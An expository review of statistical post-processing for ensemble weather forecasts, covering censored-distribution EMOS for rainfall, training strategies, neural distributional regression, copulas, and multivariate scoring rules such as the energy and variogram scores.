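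A distribution for rain must have no negative values, a positive probability of exactly zero, and a long right tail. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, met all three requirements by censoring a GEV distribution at zero. Truncation discards the probability below zero and scales up the rest. Censoring moves the probability below zero onto the value zero and leaves the rest unchanged:

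P(Y ≤ y) = G(y) for y ≥ 0, and 0 for y < 0

The probability of a dry period is therefore G(0), and the same few parameters determine both whether it rains and how much.

Scheuerer's regression predicts m, the mean of the GEV distribution before censoring, and its scale σ:

m = α₀ + α₁X̄ + α₂D, σ = β₀ + β₁·MD

Here X̄ is the ensemble mean and D is the fraction of members without rain. MD is the average absolute difference between two members, which is less sensitive to a single extreme member than the standard deviation is. Scheuerer fitted the coefficients each day to data from all stations over the previous 30 days. Some coefficients fluctuated unrealistically from day to day, so he started each optimization from the previous day's values and stopped it after one step. This made the coefficients smoother and the forecasts slightly better.

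He tested the method on 6-hour rainfall at about 1,130 German stations in 2011, using a 20-member ensemble on a 2.8 km grid. It lowered the raw ensemble's CRPS by 5.4 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for an extended form of logistic regression and 2.4 per cent for BMA. The difference between the first two may be due to chance.

A fine-scale model may correctly predict that a shower will occur but place it 30 km from where it falls. Scheuerer allowed for this by averaging each member's forecasts over the surrounding area, with more weight on nearer points, and by using the variation within that area as an extra predictor of σ. A radius of 60 km worked best and raised the improvement over the raw ensemble to about 7.2 per cent. Adjusting for the higher normal rainfall of mountains raised it to 7.6 per cent.

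Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions*, replaced the GEV with a gamma distribution. A gamma distribution has no negative values to censor, so they first shifted it to the left by an amount δ. If G is the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ, then

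P(Y ≤ y) = G(y + δ) for y ≥ 0, so that P(Y = 0) = G(δ)

For example, if k = 1, θ = 4 mm and δ = 2 mm, the probability of no rain is 1 − e^(−2/4), or 39 per cent, and the probability of more than 5 mm is e^(−7/4), or 17 per cent.

Scheuerer and Hamill found that observed rainfall amounts are strongly skewed when the forecast amount is small, and less skewed as the forecast amount grows. The gamma distribution fits this pattern too. Its shape parameter is k = μ²/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation before the shift. Because σ grows more slowly than μ, k increases with the forecast amount, which makes the distribution less skewed.

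Their simplest regression has three coefficients and describes each forecast as a departure from the long-run distribution at that place and time of year, which has mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c:

μ = μ_c · (α₁ + α₂ · X̄/X̄_c), σ = α₃ · σ_c · √(μ/μ_c)

Here X̄_c is the long-run average of the ensemble mean. The forecast uncertainty grows with the expected amount even without the ensemble spread as a predictor. Scheuerer and Hamill then added the spread, the predicted moisture in the air, the fraction of wet members and a curved relation between X̄ and μ. Together, these additions raised the skill score, which measures the improvement in CRPS over long-run frequencies, by only 0.010 to 0.015. The spread helped in the cool season, but in the warm season it added nothing and, at longer lead times, made the forecasts worse.

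*Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (Baran and Nemoda, 2015) simplified the method to an ordinary EMOS regression, with μ linear in the members and σ² = b₀ + b₁X̄, where X̄ is the ensemble mean. Versions that used the ensemble variance or MD instead of the mean to predict σ² were significantly worse. For 24-hour rainfall in the western United States in 2008, the CRPS was 2.25 mm, against 2.28 for Scheuerer's censored GEV, 2.36 for BMA and 2.93 for the raw ensemble. In Hungary, where the raw ensemble was already well calibrated, the new model scored 0.465, the censored GEV 0.477, BMA 0.532 and the raw ensemble 0.485, so BMA made the forecasts worse. The Hungarian test included only 394 observations with rain. In the American data, BMA was better at predicting whether it would rain at all, and the two EMOS models were better for heavy rain.

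The gamma and GEV versions are similar enough that both have stayed in use. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses Scheuerer's censored GEV as its EMOS model for rain.

### Local, regional and semi-local training

The 2005 method pooled all stations in the region and fitted one set of coefficients. This regional training needs only a short period, because 500 stations provide 15,000 cases in 30 days. However, it cannot correct errors specific to one station, such as those caused by a valley missing from the model's terrain. Local training fits separate coefficients for each station from that station's own past data. It usually gives better forecasts if the record is long enough, but 30 days provide only 30 cases per station.

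Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, compared regional and local EMOS on 48-hour temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for German stations in 2016. With one year of training data, the CRPS was 1.01 for regional EMOS and 0.90 for local EMOS, compared with 1.16 for the raw ensemble. With nine years of training data, the CRPS for local EMOS was still 0.90.

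Semi-local training groups similar stations and fits one set of coefficients per group. Baran and Lakatos (2024), in *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models*, describe a method that Lerch and Baran introduced in 2017. It represents each station by quantiles of its observed values and of its forecast errors during the training period. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups stations with similar quantiles. Using a single group is regional training, and using one group per station is local training. In Lerch's tests on European wind speed, semi-local training gave better forecasts than the standard methods and avoided numerical problems when the models had many coefficients.

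Local coefficients cannot be estimated for a place without a station. Baran and Lakatos therefore grouped places by their ensemble forecasts alone, which are available everywhere, and gave each place without observations the coefficients of the group it most resembled. They fitted wind speed models at 506 stations in Europe, Asia and Australia and tested them at 168 others. The method gave better forecasts than regional EMOS and the raw ensemble. Assigning places to groups by geographical distance gave worse results than assigning them by forecast similarity.

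### Reforecasts and ECMWF's station tests

Reforecasts give a long training record from one unchanged model, but the weather service has to pay for the extra computing.

Scheuerer and Hamill measured how much a long reforecast record improves rain forecasts. They had 11-member reforecasts for every day from 2002 to 2013 and compared training on eleven years with training on one or three. With only one year, the skill score for forecasts of more than 25 mm in 12 hours, made 12 to 24 hours ahead, was up to 0.1 lower than with eleven. The forecasts became overconfident because the regression had overfitted the small sample. Adding data from 19 similar places to the single year gave almost twice as many cases as the eleven-year record, but the forecasts were still worse than those trained on eleven years and not quite as good as those trained on three. One year contains a limited range of weather,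 and data from other places do not fully make up for this.

Richardson, Hemri and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*, reported a trial covering temperature, wind speed, 24-hour rainfall and total cloud cover, in which EMOS did best for every variable. They used forecasts from 2002 to 2014 for about 4,000 stations worldwide for temperature and wind and about 3,000 for rain and cloud. They chose the method from preliminary tests on European stations only. They used a normal distribution for temperature, a truncated normal for the square root of wind speed, a censored GEV for rain, and a mixture for cloud cover that allows for completely clear and completely overcast skies. They fitted each station separately, and the best training periods were one year for wind, two for temperature and five for rain and cloud.

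At European stations, the corrected temperature forecast for day 6 was about as good as the raw forecast for day 4. The gain was also about two days for cloud cover, more than two for wind speed and at least one for rain. ECMWF's forecasts of the large-scale atmosphere improve by about one day per decade, so Richardson and colleagues equated the gain with 10 to 20 years of model development. The comparison is loose because EMOS corrects local errors at stations, where the raw model is weakest. The relative benefit for temperature was the same in 2014 as in 2004, although the raw forecasts had improved, which suggests that the correction was still useful with better models. The benefit was also consistent across stations, and even ten days ahead the correction made temperature forecasts worse at only four of them.

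Richardson and colleagues also tried training on ECMWF's reforecasts, which then had five members and ran once a week for the same date in each of the previous 20 years. For temperature in the winter of 2013/14, the results did not differ significantly from those obtained with past operational forecasts at any lead time. Five members give a poor estimate of the spread, and ECMWF was about to increase the number to eleven.

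### Many predictors

Standard EMOS predicts temperature from temperature forecasts alone, though the errors in those forecasts may depend on cloud, humidity or soil moisture. Adding many such predictors makes the regression hard to fit. With forty predictors, it would need 82 coefficients, 41 each for the mean and the spread, while a year of data from one station has only 365 cases. Such a model would overfit the training data and forecast badly.

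Messner and colleagues offered a solution in 2017, which Rasp and Lerch describe and test. The mean is linear in all the predictors, and so is the logarithm of the standard deviation:

μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, log σ = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + … + γₚxₚ

Gradient boosting fits the coefficients by maximizing the likelihood instead of minimizing the CRPS. All coefficients start at zero. At each step the algorithm finds the predictor most closely related to the remaining errors of the forecast distribution and moves that predictor's coefficient slightly in the direction that improves the fit. If it stops early, most of the unimportant predictors still have coefficients of zero. The same approach works for other variables. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) includes a boosted EMOS for wind gusts that selects from the means and standard deviations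 of 55 weather variables.

Boosting still requires someone to choose the form of the equations. Rasp and Lerch replaced them with a small neural network, now known as a distributional regression network. The predictive distribution is the same normal distribution as in EMOS, and only the path from the predictors to μ and σ changes:

h = max(0, Wx + w), (μ, σ) = Vh + v

The vector x holds the predictors, and the matrices W and V and the vectors w and v hold the weights learned in training. The first equation computes a hidden layer, and replacing negative values with zero lets the network represent curved relations and interactions. Training minimizes the same closed-form CRPS that Gneiting and colleagues used.

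Rasp and Lerch trained one network for all stations. To let its output vary by station, they gave each station two extra input numbers, called an embedding, which the training determines along with the weights. Without a hidden layer, the embedding can only add a constant to μ and σ for each station. A hidden layer also lets it change how strongly the other predictors affect μ and σ at that station.

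The 42 predictors were the ensemble means and standard deviations of temperature and other variables, and station characteristics such as altitude. The scores below are for 2016 at 499 German stations.

| Mean CRPS for temperature | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Regional EMOS | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Local EMOS | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Local EMOS with boosting | 0.85 | 0.80 |
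| Network, no hidden layer, temperature predictors only | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Network, no hidden layer, all predictors and embedding | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Network, hidden layer, all predictors and embedding | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The network with no hidden layer and only temperature predictors is nearly the same model as regional EMOS and scored about the same. With the longer training period, the best network improved on local EMOS by 13 per cent. Boosted EMOS, which has the same kind of linear formulas as ordinary EMOS, improved on local EMOS by 11 per cent, so most of the gain came from the additional predictors. The network was significantly better than boosted EMOS at 30 per cent of the stations and significantly worse at no more than 2 per cent. At coastal and offshore stations, the locally fitted methods were often better.

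Rasp and Lerch measured the importance of each predictor by shuffling its values at random and recording how much the CRPS increased. After the mean temperature forecast, the altitudes of the station and the model grid point mattered most, together with variables related to sunshine. The standard deviation of the temperature forecasts mattered little. Its correlation with the forecast error was only 0.15, lower than the 0.33 that Gneiting and colleagues found for pressure. The corrected forecasts were better mainly because their means were more accurate and their distributions generally wider. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, likewise got better forecasts when they gave their network only the ensemble means of the weather variables, without the standard deviations.

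These results are from 2018 and 2021, and the method has since spread widely. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) says the main disadvantage of the approach is that a more complex network needs a larger training set. The 2018 scores are consistent with this, since eight more years of data improved the best network by 5 per cent but did not improve ordinary local EMOS. EMOS remains a standard choice, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes it as well established in operational use and treats the networks as its non-linear extension.

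*Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (September 2026) compares EMOS with three kinds of neural network: a simple one of the 2018 type, a graph neural network that passes information between neighbouring places, and a transformer that learns which places are relevant to one another. All three networks predict the location and scale of a normal distribution, or of one truncated at zero, and are trained by minimizing the closed-form CRPS, as in EMOS. The graph network and the transformer use information from several places, but each predictive distribution is still for one variable at one place and one lead time.

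## What is lost when each variable is corrected separately

Statisticians call each component of a forecast for several quantities a margin, meaning one variable at one place and one lead time. Many decisions depend on several margins at once, but accurate margins do not determine how likely particular values are to occur together. If rain and frost each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of both can be anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

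### Dependence between variables, places and lead times

Road crews who grit against ice need to know whether rain and frost will coincide, which depends on the relationship between two variables. Flood forecasters need the total rainfall over a river basin, which depends on the relationship between places. They also need to know whether one wet hour will follow another, which depends on the relationship between lead times. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, also name air traffic control and renewable energy as uses for joint forecasts. In their example, a joint forecast of five weather variables on a grid of 500 by 500 points, at ten heights and 72 lead times, has 900 million margins.

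A raw ensemble contains these relationships because each member is a complete run of the weather model. If a low-pressure system moves quickly in member 7, the pressure falls early in Hamburg and soon afterwards in Berlin, and the wind, cloud and temperature change to match. If the system stalls in member 12, all these changes come later. The values at the two cities therefore rise and fall together across the members.

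The model can still get the relationships between variables wrong, and a small ensemble estimates them poorly. Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2012), in *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors*, used eight members and warned that correlations computed from so few can be physically unrealistic. If two quantities are uncorrelated, the correlation computed from eight members has a standard deviation of about 0.38, compared with about 0.14 for 50 members.

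### Berlin and Hamburg

Schefzik and colleagues illustrate the loss with a 24-hour ECMWF forecast of temperature and sea level pressure in Berlin and Hamburg for 2 a.m. on 27 May 2010. In scatterplots of the 50 raw members, members that were warm in Berlin tended to be warm in Hamburg too, and higher temperatures went with lower pressure.

They then corrected each margin separately and drew 50 values from each corrected distribution. This improved the bias and spread of each margin, but the patterns in the scatterplots disappeared. The first value drawn for Berlin has no connection to the first value drawn for Hamburg, so a new "member" can combine the warmest temperature in one city with the coldest in the other.

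For the night of 25 April 2011, Schefzik and colleagues corrected temperature forecasts at 1,221 grid points over Germany and its surroundings. The raw ensemble members had smooth, plausible patterns but were too cold overall, especially in the Alps. Drawing separately from the corrected distribution at each point removed the cold bias but produced speckled maps in which neighbouring points had unrelated temperatures.

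The margins in both examples came from Bayesian model averaging, but EMOS has the same problem, because the loss comes from drawing from each margin separately. The EMOS regression for Berlin contains no information about Hamburg, so a user who combines the margins this way adds the assumption that they are independent. Schuhen and colleagues call the result Independent EMOS.

### What independence does to averages and differences

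Suppose ten stations each have a forecast error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error over n stations is

Var = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.8 this is 0.82σ², so the average has a standard deviation of 0.91σ. Averaging ten stations hardly reduces the uncertainty, because their forecast errors tend to have the same sign. If the errors are assumed to be independent, the formula gives 0.1σ² and a standard deviation of 0.32σ, which makes the forecast interval nearly three times too narrow. If σ is 2 °C, the correct 90 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus 3.0 °C. The interval that assumes independence is plus or minus 1.0 °C and would contain the true average only about 43 per cent of the time, even though the forecast for each station is perfectly calibrated.

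For differences between stations, the error goes the other way, and assuming independence makes the spread too large. The difference between two station errors has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so its standard deviation is 0.63σ when ρ is 0.8 and 1.41σ under independence. This is why the maps look speckled. Forecasts that ignore positive dependence are too confident about regional averages and totals and exaggerate contrasts between neighbouring places.

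### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

A theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 separates the two parts of the problem. Let F₁, …, F_L be the cumulative distribution functions of L margins, and let F be their joint distribution function, so that F(y₁, …, y_L) is the probability that every quantity is at or below its own threshold. Sklar's theorem states that there is always a function C with

F(y₁, …, y_L) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_L(y_L))

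The function C is a copula, a joint distribution function whose margins are all uniform between 0 and 1. It describes how the quantities depend on one another, regardless of their units and individual distributions. If those distributions are continuous, C is unique.

The independence copula is the product C(u₁, …, u_L) = u₁ × … × u_L. If two stations each have a 20 per cent chance of frost, this copula gives a 4 per cent chance of frost at both. If the two temperatures are jointly normal with correlation 0.8, the chance is about 13 per cent. The two cases have the same margins and differ only in the copula.

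Because of the theorem, forecasters can keep their EMOS margins, with a normal distribution for temperature and a censored one for rain, and combine them with a copula from another source. The reordering methods depend on this, since they take the copula from the raw ensemble or from past weather.

### The energy score

The CRPS cannot detect a wrong copula, because it judges one margin at a time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report that became a journal article in 2007, extended it to several quantities. The result is the energy score. For a joint forecast F and a vector of observations **y**, it is

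ES(F, **y**) = E‖**X** − **y**‖ − ½ E‖**X** − **X**′‖

As in the CRPS, **X** and **X**′ are independent draws from the forecast. The symbol ‖·‖ is straight-line distance, so two errors of 3 °C and 4 °C make a distance of 5 °C. For one quantity, the formula becomes the CRPS. The score is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score.

When all margins share a unit, the score has that unit too. If the forecast combines temperature in degrees with pressure in hectopascals, the variable with the larger numbers dominates the distance. Schefzik and colleagues therefore recommend first dividing each margin by the standard deviation of its observations.

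The energy score is strictly proper, but it changes little when the forecast correlation is wrong. Suppose two quantities are standard normal with a true correlation of 0.5. The correct forecast has an expected energy score of 0.871, while a forecast with the same margins but no correlation scores 0.879, only about 0.9 per cent worse.

The average squared distance between a forecast draw and the observation is the sum of the variances of the differences in the two variables, so it does not depend on correlation and is 4 for both forecasts. Correlation does change the average distance, but only slightly, from 1.743 for the correct forecast to 1.765 for the independent one. The independent forecast's draws are also a little further apart from each other, which raises the second term from 0.871 to 0.886 and offsets about two thirds of that increase.

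Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, calculated how much ignoring correlation can worsen the energy score. In the worst case, all components are perfectly correlated and the forecaster gets the means and variances right but treats the components as independent. The score is then 7.4 per cent worse for two normal components, and the difference grows with the number of components but stays below 15 per cent. Less extreme errors have a much smaller effect. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.4, the score worsens by less than 2 per cent.

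In Pinson and Tastu's simulations, errors in the mean changed the score far more than errors in the correlation did, and errors in the variance fell in between. Overstating the correlation also worsened the score more than understating it by the same amount. Pinson and Tastu point out that this weakens the incentive for forecasters to give up the assumption of independence.

They also noticed that some published gains exceeded their limit, which they said they could not explain. One of these came from Schuhen and colleagues, who corrected the west–east and south–north components of the wind at 79 stations in the Pacific Northwest in 2008. Independent EMOS had an energy score of 2.43 m/s, 21 per cent worse than the 2.01 m/s of a joint version with nearly identical means and variances. The correlations in the joint version never exceeded 0.35, and by the calculation above, ignoring a correlation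 that large should worsen the score by about 0.4 per cent.

The independent forecasts probably scored so badly for some reason other than the missing correlation. This may also be true at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, where Schuhen and colleagues found that separate correction with local data scored 2.40, worse than the raw ensemble at 2.25.

### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed an alternative in 2015, in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. They borrowed the idea from geostatistics, where a variogram describes how much values at two places typically differ. The variogram score of order p is

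VS(F, **y**) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ )²

For each pair of components, the score compares the observed difference with the difference expected from the forecast. The value of p is usually 0.5 or 1. The weights wᵢⱼ can make some pairs count more than others, though many studies weight all pairs equally. A pair can be two stations, two variables or two lead times. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) applies the score to lead times, citing the energy score's low sensitivity to wrong correlations.

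In the example with a true correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two quantities has a standard deviation of 1, but the independent forecast puts it at 1.41. With p = 1, the expected variogram score per pair is 0.363 for the correct forecast and 0.473 for the independent one, which is 30 per cent worse. The energy scores of the two forecasts differed by only 0.9 per cent. Scheuerer and Hamill found the same contrast between the two scores in simulations and with corrected wind speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado.

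The variogram score does not penalize a bias shared by all stations. If a forecast is 3 °C too warm at every station, the differences between stations are still right, so the score does not change. It is proper but not strictly proper, so a wrong forecast can score as well as the true distribution.

Errors in the spread and the correlation can also cancel. In the same example, an independent forecast with half the correct variance gives the difference a standard deviation of 1, and its variogram score equals that of the correct forecast. The variogram score would therefore not detect the overconfidence or the missing dependence. The CRPS of each margin would detect the overconfidence, which is a good reason to report both scores.

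The score is also less sensitive to errors in negative correlations. Forecasting a correlation of 0.6 when the true value is 0.8 makes the standard deviation of the difference 41 per cent too large, whereas forecasting −0.6 when the true value is −0.8 makes it only 6 per cent too small. In weather forecasting this matters mainly for pairs such as temperature and pressure, whose errors can be negatively correlated, because errors at neighbouring stations tend to be positively correlated.

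### Is the energy score really insensitive?

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, reproduced Pinson and Tastu's percentages but disagreed with their conclusion. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast correlation of 0.3, the energy score was 5 per cent worse and the variogram score about 25 per cent worse. Ziel and Berk argued that the percentage is the wrong measure, because much of an energy score comes from uncertainty that no forecast can remove, so even a large error adds only a small percentage. In their view, a score should be judged by whether the difference between two forecasts stands out from its random variation.

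The Diebold–Mariano test measures this by taking the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each case, averaging the differences, and dividing by the standard error of that average. Researchers usually treat values above about 2 or below about −2 as significant. Much of the random variation cancels in the differences because both forecasts are scored against the same observations.

Ziel and Berk repeated the simulation with 512 forecast cases. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score gave a test value of at least about 4 when the forecast correlation was −0.5 or lower, or 0.4 or higher. The corresponding thresholds were −0.5 and 0.6 for the variogram score, and −0.4 and 0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score suits this simulation perfectly because it is in effect the logarithmic score of a multivariate normal distribution. The energy score was therefore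 almost as powerful as the Dawid–Sebastiani score and slightly more powerful than the variogram score, although the variogram score did better when the correlations were large and positive.

Another of their results supports the argument that a larger percentage difference does not necessarily make a score better at detecting a wrong forecast. They designed a score that multiplies the average CRPS by an energy score for the copula alone. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this score was about 12 per cent worse for the wrong forecast, more than twice the percentage difference in the plain energy score. Yet it was less powerful than the plain energy score in the significance tests.

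Their simulations were favourable to the energy score in some respects. They used 16,384 random draws per forecast, but a weather ensemble typically has 50 members or fewer, and a small sample adds noise to the score. Their 512 cases were also independent, unlike the weather on successive days. Pinson and Tastu had already warned that sampling noise is a particular problem for a score that reacts weakly. In their example of a wind power forecast with 645 components, computing one year of hourly energy scores took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores, with only ten scenarios per forecast.

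Ziel and Berk are right that a 1 per cent difference in the energy score can be real and important. In two dimensions, ignoring a perfect correlation worsens the score by at most 7.4 per cent, so a small gain may be most of the possible improvement. Pinson and Tastu's result still matters when a method changes both the margins and the dependence, because improvements in the margins can easily hide a loss of dependence.

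The Dawid–Sebastiani score reacts strongly to correlation, but it is difficult to use with ensembles. For a forecast with mean vector **μ** and covariance matrix Σ, it is

DSS = log det Σ + (**y** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**y** − **μ**)

The formula requires the inverse of Σ. If Σ is estimated from an ensemble, the inverse exists only when there are more members than components, so an estimate for 100 stations from 50 members has no inverse without further assumptions.

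### Rank histograms for several quantities

A rank histogram requires sorting the members, but vectors have no natural order, as Möller, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir note in *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* (2012). For example, if one forecast is warmer than another in Berlin but colder in Hamburg, neither ranks above the other.

Gneiting, Stanberry and colleagues described a way to check the calibration of a joint forecast in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008). They pool the m member vectors with the observed vector and give each vector a pre-rank, the number of vectors in the pool that are no larger than it in any component. They then sort the pre-ranks, breaking ties at random, and record the position of the observation. Over many forecasts, the histogram of these positions should be flat if the joint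 forecast is calibrated.

The multivariate rank histogram works with two or three components but fails with many. If ten components are independent, the chance that one random vector lies below another in all ten is 1 in 1,024. Almost all pre-ranks are then tied, and breaking the ties at random makes the histogram nearly flat even when the forecast is bad. For this reason, Schefzik and colleagues used the method for at most three components.

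Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, replaced the pre-rank with two others that work in high dimensions. The average rank is the mean of a vector's ranks across its components. The band depth measures how central a vector is within the pool, so an observation at the edge of the ensemble in most components gets a low value.

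In the ten-station example, a histogram of average ranks would show that the errors are wrongly assumed to be independent. The ten errors in each forecast member would partly cancel, so all members would have average ranks near the middle. The real errors tend to have the same sign at all stations, so the observation would often have the highest or lowest average rank, and the histogram would be U-shaped.

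For one variable, a U-shaped histogram means that the ensemble spread is too small, but here the spread at every station is right. With the 2008 pre-rank, Schuhen and colleagues found a hump-shaped histogram for their independent wind forecasts, which they also attributed to the missing dependence. The shape of a multivariate histogram is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pre-rank produced it.

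*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) addresses this problem of interpretation by letting the forecaster choose a simple pre-rank, the function that reduces a vector to one number, to suit the property of interest. Earlier pre-ranks were designed to keep as much information as possible. If the pre-rank is the mean of the components, the histogram shows whether regional averages are calibrated, and if it is their variance, the histogram shows whether contrasts within the region are calibrated. Another pre-rank measures how strongly the components depend on one another.

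A calibrated forecast gives a flat histogram for any pre-rank function, so a histogram that is not flat shows that the property measured by that function is wrong. A flat histogram for one property gives little information about the others. Allen and Ziegel (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate ensemble forecasts*, therefore recommend using several pre-ranks side by side.

### Raw and separately corrected forecasts compared

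Schefzik and colleagues scored forecasts before and after separate correction at the Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg airports, 48 hours ahead, from May 2010 to April 2011. For pressure, the correction lowered the CRPS by 4 to 5 per cent at each airport. The joint energy score fell by only 0.3 per cent, from 1.478 to 1.473, so nearly all the gain disappeared when the three corrected distributions were combined as if independent. For temperature, the energy score fell by 18 per cent, from 2.342 to 1.929.

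Schefzik and colleagues explain that pressure errors are correlated over the 250 to 400 km between the cities, while correlations in temperature errors are negligible at that distance. Correcting each place separately therefore loses little if the places are far enough apart for the variable in question. Temperature errors at neighbouring points are closely related, however, as the speckled maps show.

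Lakatos (2026) makes a larger comparison in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, which proposes a new reordering method. Lakatos used 48-hour forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for wind speed at 129 stations and temperature at 69 stations in Germany, from April to December 2016, and corrected each station's forecast using EMOS with regional training. For the joint scores, Lakatos represented each corrected distribution by 50 evenly spaced quantiles and treated the stations as independent.

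| | Raw ensemble | Corrected separately | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wind speed, 129 stations** | | | |
| CRPS | 0.976 | 0.850 | 13% better |
| Energy score | 15.89 | 15.22 | 4% better |
| Variogram score | | | worse |
| **Temperature, 69 stations** | | | |
| CRPS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 12% better |
| Energy score | 11.84 | 11.47 | 3% better |
| Variogram score | | | worse |

The energy scores are much larger than the CRPS because they measure distances over all stations at once. All the differences, including the worsening of the variogram score, were highly significant in Diebold–Mariano tests.

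Separate correction improved the CRPS and the energy score, so a user who looked only at these would miss the loss of dependence between stations. The energy score combines that loss with the gain in the margins, and here the gain was larger. The variogram score shows the loss more clearly because it responds mainly to differences between stations, which independent forecasts exaggerate.

The raw ensemble's better variogram score shows that its members predicted the differences between stations better than the separately corrected forecasts did, although the raw forecast for a single station was worse on average. It does not prove that the raw ensemble had the right dependence between stations, because a bias shared by all stations does not change the score, and errors in spread cannot be distinguished from errors in correlation by the score alone.

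## Two wind components in one distribution, 2012 onwards

Correcting each variable separately discards the dependence between them. One remedy is to fit a joint distribution from the start. The smallest case is the wind at one station, which has a west–east component u, positive when the air moves towards the east, and a south–north component v, positive when it moves towards the north. The speed is √(u² + v²), and the direction is the angle of the arrow (u, v). A joint forecast of u and v therefore also gives probabilities for the speed, the direction and the crosswind on a runway.

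The uncertainty in a crosswind forecast depends on how the errors in u and v are related. Suppose a runway points north-east and the forecast errors in both components have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The crosswind is (u − v)/√2, so its error variance is σ²(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.84σ, and a forecaster who assumes independence issues an interval about 20 per cent too wide. The same forecaster's interval for the wind along the runway is about 12 per cent too narrow.

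### Bivariate EMOS

Schuhen and colleagues used a bivariate normal distribution, a bell-shaped surface over the plane of u and v whose contours are ellipses. With z_u = (u − μ_u)/σ_u and z_v = (v − μ_v)/σ_v, its density is

f(u, v) = exp{ −(z_u² − 2ρ·z_u·z_v + z_v²) / [2(1 − ρ²)] } / [2π·σ_u·σ_v·√(1 − ρ²)]

The distribution has five parameters: two means, two variances and the correlation ρ. The means and variances follow the usual EMOS regression, one component at a time:

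μ_u = a_u + b_u·ū, σ_u² = c_u + d_u·s_u²

μ_v = a_v + b_v·v̄, σ_v² = c_v + d_v·s_v²

Here ū and v̄ are the ensemble means, and s_u² and s_v² are the ensemble variances. Separate weights for the eight members of the University of Washington ensemble improved the forecasts very slightly, so Schuhen and colleagues kept the ensemble means.

They did not take ρ from the ensemble, because eight members give an unreliable correlation. They looked instead at 23,250 past forecasts from 2007 and sorted them by the ensemble mean wind into nine sectors: a central disc for winds up to 2 m/s and eight sectors of direction around it. Within each sector they computed the correlation between the observed u and v. It changed markedly with the direction of the forecast wind, and they described the change with a cosine:

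ρ = r · cos[(2π/360)(kθ + φ)] + s

Here θ is the direction of the ensemble mean wind in degrees, and k, which is 1, 2 or 3, is the number of times the correlation rises and falls as that direction goes once round the compass. The phase φ shifts the curve, r sets its amplitude and s sets its average level. The condition |r| + |s| ≤ 1 keeps ρ between −1 and 1.

For the whole Pacific Northwest they chose k = 2 and obtained r = 0.20, s = −0.15 and φ = −61.9 degrees, which make ρ about 0.03 for south-westerly and north-easterly winds and about −0.33 for north-westerly and south-easterly ones. One would expect two cycles if the errors are larger along the wind than across it. The long axis of the error ellipse then lies along the wind, so the correlation is positive when u and v have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The negative s shifts the curve downwards.

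### Fitting, and a forecast for Seattle-Tacoma Airport

Schuhen and colleagues first fitted the cosine to the 2007 correlations by weighted least squares, giving more weight to sectors with more observations, and left it unchanged throughout 2008. Each day they then estimated the a's and b's by ordinary linear regression on a recent training period. With the means and the correlation fixed, they chose the c's and d's that maximized the likelihood of the same training data.

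The regional version trains on the last 30 days and the local version on the last 40, though any training period between 20 and 80 days worked well. The local version fits a separate cosine for each station. This was harder because some stations had very few observations in some sectors.

The forecasts for Seattle-Tacoma Airport at midnight UTC on 20 October 2008, issued 48 hours earlier, had these parameters:

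| | Local | Regional |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of u (m/s) | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Mean of v (m/s) | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Variance of u | 1.99 | 3.87 |
| Variance of v | 4.00 | 4.31 |
| Correlation | 0.33 | −0.02 |

The local correlation of 0.33 is slightly above the 0.31 that the published coefficients for the airport allow, and rounding does not fully explain the difference. With this correlation, the chance that both components exceed their means is 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if they were uncorrelated. If u is one standard deviation (1.41 m/s) above its mean, the expected value of v rises by 0.33 × 2.00, or 0.66 m/s.

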